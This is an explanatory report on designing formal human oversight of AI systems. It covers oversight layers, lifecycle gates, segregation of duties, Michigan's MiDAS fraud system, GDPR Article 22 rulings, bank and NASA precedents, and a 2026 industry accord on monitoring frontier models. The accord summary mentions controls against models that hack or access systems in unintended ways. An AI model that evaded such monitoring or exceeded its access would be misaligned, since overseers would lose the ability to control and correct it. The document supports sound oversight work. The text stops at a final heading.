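# Formal human oversight of AI systems: checks and balances that find problems early

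## What formal human oversight of an AI system is

Human oversight of an AI system is the deliberate, assigned work of monitoring the system and intervening to reduce its risks. It becomes formal when an organisation writes down the roles, powers and procedures and binds the people who build and run the system to them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its oversight framework with a hospital that uses AI to read head scans. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings.

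The AI tool looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. It highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and moves worrying scans up the queue. A radiologist or emergency doctor then reads the images, diagnoses the patient and signs a report. The task includes both the tool's work and the doctor's. A missed bleed delays surgery, and a false alarm sends a patient for treatment they don't need. The tool does worse when the patient moved during the scan, when earlier surgery has changed the anatomy, or when the scanner differs from those that produced its training data.

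A second set of jobs involves checking the work. A senior radiologist audits past diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy. If they find a problem, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. These people are overseers because they are assigned to monitor the system and have the right to intervene.

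Doing a task and overseeing the AI tool used for it are separate roles, but one person can fill both at once. A radiologist does this when they see that the tool has mislabeled a harmless calcification as blood and override it (replace its output with a human decision).

### The parts of the definition

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate activity, often spread across an organisation, in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

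"Deliberate" means that somebody must assign the role, train the person who fills it and give them a place in the organisation. This excludes a colleague who happens to notice something odd. "Distributed" means that several people may share the work, each with a stated part. For example, an operator might watch individual outputs while developers study the system's behaviour over months.

Monitoring an AI system means comparing what it does against a criterion, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm, so watching it without knowing what would count as wrong isn't monitoring. Intervening can mean anything from correcting one output to redesigning the system, and it requires the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out.

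Human oversight can be effective in three increasingly demanding ways. In handover, a person takes over once the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must spot a bad output that the system presents as normal. In synergy, people correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, ideally until human and machine together do better than either would separately. Synergy matters because overseers make mistakes too, and a reviewer (an overseer who examines individual outputs) adds a risk by overriding a correct finding.

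The right test of oversight is how much harm it avoids, but this test is hard to apply. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on how people take part in automated decisions, Baum and Laux (2026) concede that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough".

### Three layers, and what each can see

A radiologist reading one scan can't tell whether an AI tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another. Someone reviewing monthly totals might notice the difference, but too late to help a patient scanned this morning. Gaube and colleagues therefore split oversight into at least three layers.

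The reporting radiologist oversees the tool in real time. For each case, she sees the tool's flag, confidence score and highlighted region, along with the images, earlier scans and the patient's history. She can ignore or override the output, look again, ask for a second opinion or call the neurosurgeon. Her correction protects that patient but doesn't change the tool, which may repeat the error on the next scan.

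In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers look for problems across cases by reviewing alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports and even the number of IT tickets. They typically do this every week or month, or after an incident. They can have the model recalibrated or retrained, redesign its alerts, narrow its use or suspend it. The typical weakness of this oversight is that averages can hide a rare error of great clinical importance.

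Compliance oversight checks whether the system meets legal, contractual and certification requirements. Compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators rely on audit findings, adverse event notices and negligence claims. They can order retraining, restrict use, impose sanctions or withdraw approval. In the framework's head-scan example, this layer responds to periodic audits and serious incidents, which is surely closer to how regulators work than the real-time monitoring the framework describes at another point.

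The layers depend on each other for information. An override that the radiologist never reports helps her patient and teaches the hospital nothing.

### Approving, watching and setting limits

The layers describe who looks at what, while Baum and Laux base their classification on what happens if the person does nothing. An approver, or person "in the loop", must approve an output before it can take effect. A watcher, or person "on the loop", can stop an output that would otherwise take effect. An older and influential scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" just one step below "the human has a short time to veto", but if the human is absent, the computer does nothing under the first arrangement and goes ahead under the second.

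Baum and Laux call the third position anticipatory. The person sets the limits within which the system runs, observes how it behaves and revises the limits. In their example, a car asks the driver to confirm a lane change, so the driver approves. It reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver watches. In an emergency it brakes faster than anyone could react, so the only human influence is through the braking thresholds somebody set beforehand. One person can hold all these positions towards one machine. Similarly, the radiologist approves the report, because it needs her signature, but only watches the order of the queue, because the tool rearranges it by itself.

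Sources use these terms differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), drawing on EU guidelines from 2019, adds "human in command" for ultimate authority over a system and reserves "on the loop" for low-risk uses, a restriction that Baum and Laux do not make. When a policy promises a human in the loop, it is therefore useful to check what the system does if that person does not respond.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-offs between three forms of oversight. Requiring human approval of every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. Having people watch the system preserves its speed but relies on their vigilance, which fades. People who set objectives and review aggregate performance can oversee a very large system, but they see harm to individuals late. The same work calls approval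 of each action impossible by construction for an AI agent that plans and acts over a long task.

Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as the current default form of oversight, and many expected a move towards watching as confidence grows. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, looked forward to the point where "we can incrementally release the human".

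An organisation has to consider both risk and speed when it chooses how humans will oversee a system. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, match human authority to risk: a system may handle routine work such as data entry alone, may propose decisions under mandatory supervision where the risk is moderate, and may only support a human decision where the risk is high. This is a sensible starting rule, but it doesn't work for emergency braking, where the risk is high and waiting for approval would kill people. When a dangerous decision must be made that quickly, humans have to do most of their work in advance.

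Requiring approval can also lead people to believe that outputs are being checked when they are not. Baum and Laux argue that an approver is not, in that role, an overseer, because the approver is a working part of the process. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this view and concludes that routine approval provides no oversight. A radiologist who reads carefully before signing does reduce risk, but Baum and Laux can account for this because they allow one person to hold both roles. Whether or not approvers count as overseers, a signature on every output doesn't show that anybody checked the outputs. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even against other available information, gives good reason to doubt that anybody did.

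### The lifecycle, and what stays cheap to change

Much of what an overseer would want to correct in an AI system originates long before its first use. The system's lifecycle is the sequence of stages from proposal to retirement, though published versions divide it differently. Australia's government standard, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI system lifecycle*, groups the stages under discovering, operating and retiring, while *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) starts with the question of whether an AI component would bring any net benefit over the current arrangement.

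For the head-scan tool, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | What people settle | What they can still change cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Whether the hospital needs an AI tool | Everything, including the decision to have one |
| Design | What the tool predicts, who uses it, who can stop it | The task, the users and the means of stopping it |
| Data | Which scans to collect and who labels them | The mix of patients and scanners, the labelling rules |
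| Training | The type of model and how to fit it | Model settings; a missing patient group means going back for data |
| Testing | Whether the tool performs well enough | Alert thresholds, the permitted range of patients, the launch date |
| Launch | How the tool fits into the department's work | The number of sites, staff training, the screen layout |
| Use | Whether it still works as patients and equipment change | Thresholds and limits on use; deeper faults mean rebuilding while patients wait |
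| Retirement | When to withdraw it and what replaces it | The handover plan and which records to keep |

Changes take more work at later stages because each stage builds on the ones before it. Changing what the tool predicts takes an afternoon's discussion at the design stage, but after training it can mean new labels, a new model and new tests. The Digital Transformation Agency treats development as iterative, with people returning to the requirements, the data or the model because of what they discover at any point. They can always go back, but they resist it more as development proceeds.

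A gate is a point that an AI system may not pass until a named person or body has approved it based on stated evidence. *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (2025) describes a lifecycle model for factories in which passing the first gate releases the resources for full development. The approver can therefore enforce a refusal by withholding those resources, and refusing at this stage wastes the least money.

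Knowledge is also lost between stages. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes how assumptions made when framing a problem may no longer be visible at deployment, while the people who framed it may be unable to make sense of later failures. For example, if the designers assumed one make of scanner and nobody wrote that down, a radiologist using a different make has no warning that the system was designed for another.

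The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to sort a large collection of AI governance documents by lifecycle stage, and found that they mention risks most often at deployment and operation rather than at data collection. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, argues for late oversight in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Real-time oversight can stop a single faulty output, but it doesn't fix faults that came in with the data, so a reviewer has to keep catching them one at a time. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) in effect acknowledges this limit, stating that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a deficient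 design and should stay out of production until it is fixed.

### What "formal" adds

In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades based on each school's past results. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, and the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm. But according to the EDPS, the advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, and the Society faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

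People there could not act on their good intentions because they lacked the means, not the expertise. Formal oversight supplies a named role, a written power, a record and a consequence. The EDPS checklist, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions rather than a legal test, describes each of these. Under the checklist, the organisation documents who oversees the system and to whom they escalate. The overseer's task description states that they may override the system, and a formal mechanism lets them halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault. The organisation records every override and analyses the records. After a failure, it looks for the root cause and changes the system, the procedures or the training.

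The consequence is probably the easiest of these requirements to leave out. A log of overrides that no one reads meets the first three but changes nothing. A worse failure occurs when the organisation names an overseer but gives them no power. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control and can make individual overseers scapegoats for designers' or managers' mistakes.

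### Checks and balances

Well-run accounts offices solved a version of this problem long ago by not letting the clerk who prepares a payment also approve it. Someone who did both could invent a supplier and pay themselves, and an honest mistake, such as an extra zero, would go unchecked. With two people, theft needs an accomplice, and a second person can catch the mistake. The rule applies to every clerk, including the most trusted, so nobody needs to take it as an accusation.

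Public administration treats this as ordinary good management. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets out the federal government's rules for it in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which gives priority to controls that prevent a problem over those that find it afterwards. Its principle on designing controls includes a heading for "segregation of duties", the accounting term for keeping the two clerks' jobs separate.

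Checks and balances for AI divide authority so that each party can examine or block another and none approves its own work. The team that spent a year building the head-scan tool will be inclined to find its test results good enough, even if it is honest. The radiologist has a milder version of this problem, because she oversees a process she is also running. Baum and Laux accept that sometimes she is the only plausible real-time overseer. They propose putting a structurally independent person at the systemic or compliance layer, who can review the process with more detachment.

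Adding overseers does not automatically lead to more checking. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI system that scores recorded job interviews, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would rely on the other to take responsibility. The payment clerks avoid this risk because one prepares the payment, the other approves it, and each knows what the other has not done. For decisions with serious effects on people, the EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to review the case independently, with a documented way of settling disagreements.

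## Finding out which decisions a machine makes unchecked

An organisation can divide authority carefully on paper and still not know who or what decides. A bank's rules may state that a loan officer accepts or refuses each application, while the officer in fact refuses everyone with a credit score below a certain number. Although the officer has the authority, the decision power, meaning the ability to settle an outcome in practice, lies with the score. Whoever sets up oversight has to find such cases first, because checking the officer's signature comes too late if the score has already fixed the result.

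### How decision power passes to a machine

Usually nobody grants a machine the authority to make decisions unchecked. Suppose a loan officer disagrees with the machine's low score for an applicant. If she approves the loan and the applicant defaults, her manager will ask why she ignored the score. If she refuses an applicant who would have repaid, nobody finds out. Agreeing with the score is therefore safer for her career, which gives her a reason to defer on top of the automation bias that experiments have found in reviewers.

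Cutting review time has a similar effect. An officer who handles 40 applications in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each. If the bank sees that the tool speeds up the work and raises her load to 240, she has two minutes for each. She still formally makes the decision, but she has time to read only the score and not the bank statements behind it.

An appeal should catch what the first reviewer misses, but only if the person hearing it looks at new information. An appeal officer who reads the same file, with the same wrong entry, will probably reach the same answer. The applicant can't easily point out the wrong entry if nobody has told her which entries affected the decision.

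### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan removed the officer altogether from most decisions about whether someone had claimed unemployment benefits dishonestly. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $52 million computer system called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to make them. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a human double-check the system's conclusions, and had made this worse by automatically adding large fines.

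The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts the case of Grant Bauserman, who drew benefits from September 2013 to March 2014 and was eligible for them. In December 2014 the agency notified him that he had been ineligible and had misled it, and that he owed $19,910. He protested in time through the agency's website. The protest went to the state's hearing service, which sent it back to the agency, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. He sued that September. Three weeks later, after finally reviewing the information he had submitted, the agency declared its findings void. It then returned the money.

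A second claimant, Teddy Broe, said he never received his notices because the agency had posted them to an online account he had stopped using after his benefits ended. He faced a bill of more than $8,000 and lost his tax refunds until the agency reversed itself.

The state eventually re-examined the fraud findings it had made from October 2013 to August 2015, and published the results in the Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

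| How the agency first reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent of the cases. A higher figure of 93 per cent still circulates, but it comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016), so the 2017 figures are better to quote.

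The Talent Investment Agency stated that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The system was therefore often right that there was an overpayment but wrong to attribute it to fraud. This was still a serious error for claimants, because the fraud finding brought the penalty.

The error rate in the table is about half as high for cases that involved an investigator, but the investigators may not have caused the difference. The cases were not assigned at random, and the program may have referred a different kind of case to investigators. Even with a person involved, many findings were wrong. Appeals also missed most of the errors. Claimants resolved 4,955 cases through appeals, about 7 per cent of the total, but most of the unchallenged findings were overturned when they were reviewed.

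In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the system issue fraud findings and gave all of them to trained staff. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported a 4 to 3 vote. Two of the dissenters objected to courts creating such a remedy at all, while the third would have applied an older test and found no right to damages in this case. At that stage the court took the claimants' allegations as true, and no trial ever tested them because the parties settled for $20 million that October. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records the settlement's final approval on 29 January 2024. The claimants' lawyers, in Pitt, McGehee,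 Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, put the number of people sharing the money at more than 3,000.

### The argument for a check

The Michigan case illustrates the main reasons to think that this kind of decision power needs a check. One is that a program repeats its mistake with everyone whose records look alike, whereas an investigator who misreads wage records harms only the people whose cases she handles, and a colleague may read them correctly. In some Michigan cases, employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that claimants had not earned them in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with annual income.

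An automated system can repeat an error across thousands of cases, but so can a badly written staff manual. Consistency also has an advantage, since an agency that finds one faulty rule can find everyone it affected. Someone has to look for the faulty rule, though, so repetition is a much better argument for having a person study results across cases, soon after the system starts, than for putting a second person on every case.

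According to the Michigan complaint, the agency's questionnaires did not tell people why it suspected them. Someone who doesn't know the grounds of an accusation can only deny it in general terms, which gives an appeal officer nothing to investigate. Human officials sometimes refuse to explain their decisions too, but a superior or a judge can require them to. A program's decision can be explained only if somebody has kept the rule, the data and a record of how the program applied the rule to the data.

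A named person who must defend a decision next week has more reason to get it right than an institution that may have to defend it in seven years. The agency was always legally responsible for what it did, and the state eventually paid. But Bauserman sued in 2015, and the state's highest court did not settle whether he could claim damages until 2022. In the meantime, no individual had to answer for a finding that only the program had made.

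### What if the machine is better?

A human check may do harm, because people are biased and make mistakes. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, executives at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, argue in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that adding a person may merely replace machine bias with human bias. They add that people can compound a system's errors as well as correct them. The 44 per cent reversal rate among cases that went to a Michigan investigator is consistent with their argument.

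A numerical example shows why the objection is serious. Suppose a system gets 5 per cent of benefit decisions wrong and experienced officials get 8 per cent wrong. Over 10,000 decisions, the officials would make 800 errors and the system 500. Someone who defends human decisions here has to justify the 300 additional errors to the people affected.

Still, a low error rate doesn't help the 500 people the system gets wrong. Each of them needs to learn why the decision went against them, to show the missing fact to somebody who can change the decision, and to know who is accountable if that person refuses. Nobody knows the error rate until somebody independent has measured it, and Michigan's agency ran its system for almost two years before it stopped.

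A claimant in that position might fairly reply that they want a person to look at their case, even if the system is more accurate on average. This establishes that a person must be able to explain, reopen and answer for every decision, but not that a person must make them all. Where a system is more accurate than the staff, the best arrangement may be to let it decide, have someone independent check a sample of its results, and send appeals to a person who can consider new evidence and overturn the outcome.

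### When a score is itself the decision

The gap between having authority over a decision and having the power to make it arose in an EU case about a loan. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

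The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to apply this to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

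The CJEU rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automatic, and the referring German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score is itself the decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies.

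The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had a right to an explanation but no way to get one. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had worked it out.

The court applied the "solely automated" test to the making of the score, so a bank clerk who signs the refusal does not take the score outside Article 22. This conclusion rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog commentary, 2023). The court gave no percentage at which reliance on a score counts as strong, so an organisation that buys or sells scores needs to know how often the final decision follows the score.

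*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case in which a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

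### Changes to the law since 2025

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the amendment, describes it as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments seem less keen on the change than the Commission. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22.

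The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several amendments to the GDPR, including new wording on pseudonymised data and a longer deadline for reporting data breaches, but none to Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament begin only once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, Article 22 has not changed since the court ruled on SCHUFA.

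The United Kingdom loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The new rules allow solely automated decisions with significant effects in most circumstances, but keep tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone is a poor defence in Britain too. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the result.

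### Making an inventory

An organisation can look for unchecked decisions in four steps: list its systems, trace each output to its effect, rank the effects, and assign a level of oversight to each.

The list of systems has to go beyond what the IT department calls AI. It should include scores bought from outside companies, spreadsheets that sort people into groups, and features that a supplier switched on in software the organisation already had. Asking staff what they look at before they decide will uncover systems missing from purchasing records.

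Tracing takes more work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and proposes keeping an auditable chain from source data to final effect. With a fraud score, the prediction might be an 83 per cent chance of fraud, and the recommendation might be to investigate. The decision might be to stop payments, and the execution would be an instruction to the payment system. At each link, the person making the inventory asks who could have changed the result, what they could see, how long they had, and what happens if they do nothing. If payments stop after 14 days unless somebody objects, the system makes the decision whenever staff are too busy to review the case.

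The effects can then be ranked by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how many people it could affect. The following example uses an invented city housing office.

| System | If staff do nothing | Harm from a mistake | Can staff undo it? | People a year | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score for rent support | Payments stop after 14 days | Severe: eviction | The money, but perhaps not the lost home | 3,000 | A named official decides each case on the evidence before payments stop |
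| Ranking of families waiting for flats | The top family gets the next offer | Severe, and hard for the family to notice | Hardly, once another family moves in | 12,000 | An official approves each offer; an independent team audits the ranking |
| Sorting of repair requests | The request joins the suggested queue | Usually minor, but severe for a gas leak | Usually | 40,000 | The system runs alone, except that possible emergencies go straight to a person |
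| Chatbot that finds forms | The tenant gets the wrong form | Minor | Yes | 90,000 | Staff check a sample of answers from time to time |

Multiplying the three rankings into a single score would be a mistake. The chatbot reaches thirty times as many people as the fraud score, so it could rank above it even though a wrong form doesn't make anyone lose their home. It is safer to use severity and reversibility to decide whether a person must act before a decision takes effect, and to use the number of people affected to decide how much effort goes into checking results across cases.

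The same system can need different oversight for different outputs. Dinstein and Kim suggest that a customer service chatbot may need only periodic oversight when it directs people to a form, but a person in the loop when it approves a reimbursement. They also recommend choosing the person to suit the purpose of the check, since checking accuracy requires knowledge of the subject and checking compliance requires knowledge of the rules. In the housing office, an official who understands rent arrears but not the fraud score's data could be good at reviewing individual cases but the wrong person to audit the score.

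### Measuring whether the reviewers have decision power

An inventory may record that officials review every recommendation, but the organisation has to compare their work with an independent standard to find out whether they decide anything. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations in a year and reviewers change 50 of them. That 0.5 per cent change rate is as consistent with an excellent system and careful reviewers as with a poor system and reviewers who click "approve" without checking.

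The organisation therefore picks 400 of the 10,000 recommendations at random and gives them to experts who had no part in the original review. The experts decide each case from the evidence, without seeing the recommendation. They find that 20 recommendations were wrong, which is 5 per cent and implies about 500 wrong recommendations in all:

20 ÷ 400 × 10,000 = 500

Even if all 50 changes were right, the reviewers caught only 50 of about 500 errors. Their hit rate, the share of wrong outputs they flagged, was at most about 10 per cent. The system decided the outcome for at least nine in ten of its wrong recommendations, even if the reviewers were formally responsible for those decisions.

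With a sample of 400, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of wrong recommendations runs from roughly 330 to 760, so the reviewers' best possible hit rate is between about 7 and 15 per cent. The conclusion holds throughout that range. The real rate could well be lower, because some of the 50 changes may have replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one. The experts can find out by examining all 50 changes, which would take little extra work.

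A random sample is much worse at finding rare errors. If the system makes a disastrous mistake in one case in a thousand, about ten people suffer it in a year, and a sample of 400 has a 67 per cent chance of missing all of them. The organisation should add a second sample, drawn from the cases where a mistake would do the most damage, and keep its results out of the estimate for the whole 10,000.

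## Dividing authority between those who build, check and stop a system

Somebody has to choose the experts who re-decide those 400 cases, give them the files and act on their findings. A manager who does all this for her own system can pick friendly experts, leave out awkward files or ignore the report. The organisation therefore has to give these powers to different people and write down who holds which.

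### Six roles

A large organisation can split oversight of an AI system among the team that builds it, a unit that sets and tests controls, internal auditors from outside the team that built or runs it, an external evaluator, a board committee and a public regulator. How much each can achieve depends on what it may see, what it may block, whom it reports to and who can dismiss it. The table shows a sound arrangement, though many real ones are weaker.

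| Role | May see | May block | Reports to | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building team | Everything about its own system | Its own work, at any time | Head of product or operations | The same head |
| Control unit | The system, its data, test results and incident logs | Launch, major changes and continued use | An executive with no delivery targets | Chief executive, with the committee's consent |
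| Internal audit | All records, including the control unit's | Nothing directly | Board committee | Board committee |
| External evaluator | Whatever its question requires | Nothing directly, but it can publish | Board committee and the public | Board committee, for reasons it must disclose |
| Board committee | All reports, and any employee in private | Launch, continued use and funding | Full board | Shareholders, or a minister for a public body |
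| Public regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whatever the law lets it prohibit | Legislature; courts can review its orders | Government, within legal limits |

Builders know the system best and have to fix any problems that are found, so they need full access to it and the right to stop their own work, but they may not approve that work. The control unit sets limits, such as the highest acceptable error rate for any group of users, and tests the system against them. The head of the unit should not report to anyone responsible for meeting a launch date, because that person would also decide whether the head is promoted.

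Auditors and evaluators gain more from unrestricted access and a committee that must answer their findings in writing than from a veto over launches. With a veto, an auditor who approved a launch would have a reason to defend that approval when she examines the system a year later.

The committee can overrule the chief executive, which no employee can do. But its members work part-time and know mostly what others tell them, so they need to talk privately with staff as well as read reports. The regulator is the only party that the organisation neither hires nor dismisses, but it is also the furthest from the system and may be the last to learn of a fault.

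### Effective challenge in banks

Banks faced this problem earlier with mathematical models. A bank that relies on a faulty credit model can lose a great deal of money. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people analyse a model critically, identify its limitations and get it changed.

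The supervisors named three conditions for this. Challengers need incentives to criticise, which are stronger when they work apart from the developers and when the bank's pay practices support criticism. They need enough technical competence to find the faults. They also need influence, which comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior managers. Without influence, an analyst could prove that a model ignores recessions and the bank might still use it.

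The 2011 guidance allowed developers to do some of the validation themselves, provided that an independent person reviewed it critically. In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced it with revised guidance that does not cover generative and agentic AI, so a bank that wants effective challenge for an AI agent has to arrange it under its general risk management.

### NASA after Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the possible damage, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up during its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

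In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. The engineers could hardly have met that demand without images of the shuttle's wing. The Board also found that NASA's safety staff got their funding from the programme they were supposed to check.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and would verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

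NASA eventually adopted a less separate arrangement, in which technical authorities work at the same centres as the projects but have their own funding and reporting lines. If an engineer and a project manager can't agree, each can take the dispute up their own line, as far as NASA's Administrator. When a decision leaves a risk to human life, the technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people exposed to it must consent, and the manager must formally accept it.

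Most organisations could copy NASA's separate funding and its route for disputes. Consent is harder to copy, because an astronaut can refuse to fly, but someone who depends on a benefit can't easily refuse the software used by the agency that provides it.

### Laux's case for distrusting overseers

A checker with money, rank and independence can still be lazy, mistaken or too fond of the people she checks. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on human overseers, although research shows that overseers are often unreliable because they lack competence or have harmful incentives. The Act addresses their competence but gives little guidance on how to make their oversight effective.

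Laux's solution comes from democratic theory. Democracies hold elections and let courts review officials' decisions in case an official is corrupt, without assuming that any particular one is. Laux proposes six principles for designing AI oversight in the same way, which the hospital with the head-scan tool could apply as follows.

| Principle | What it could mean in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Justification | The hospital explains why it needs human oversight at this point and why these people should do it |
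| Periodical mandates | The safety officer's term ends after three years unless the hospital renews it |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide whether to resume use after a serious error |
| Limited competence of institutions | The committee that can suspend the tool cannot also buy its replacement |
| Justiciability and accountability | A patient can challenge an overseer's decision, and the overseer must answer for it |
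| Transparency | The hospital publishes how often it suspended the tool and why |

If the parties check one another, oversight doesn't require an endless chain of overseers. Internal auditors can examine the control unit, the committee can question the auditors, and a patient can take the hospital to court. The principles do have drawbacks, since a fixed term removes a safety officer just as she has learned how the tool behaves, and collective decisions take longer.

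### The White House Accord

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have accepted an outline of this division. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

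The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the short text, in which companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
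2. An internal team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company remedies any issues.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether those controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

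The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but committed to the steps whether or not that happens. Trump called the agreement morally binding, though *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

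The promise leaves out much of what makes such a division work. It doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard pointed out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can verify the gaps she lists.

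The four layers also do not specify what the evaluator may see, who can dismiss it, or whether anyone may publish its report. They give nobody express power to stop a training run or a launch. A committee that must "ensure" remediation might claim that power, but a chief executive who wants to move quickly could dispute the claim.

### What the signatories had done by December 2026

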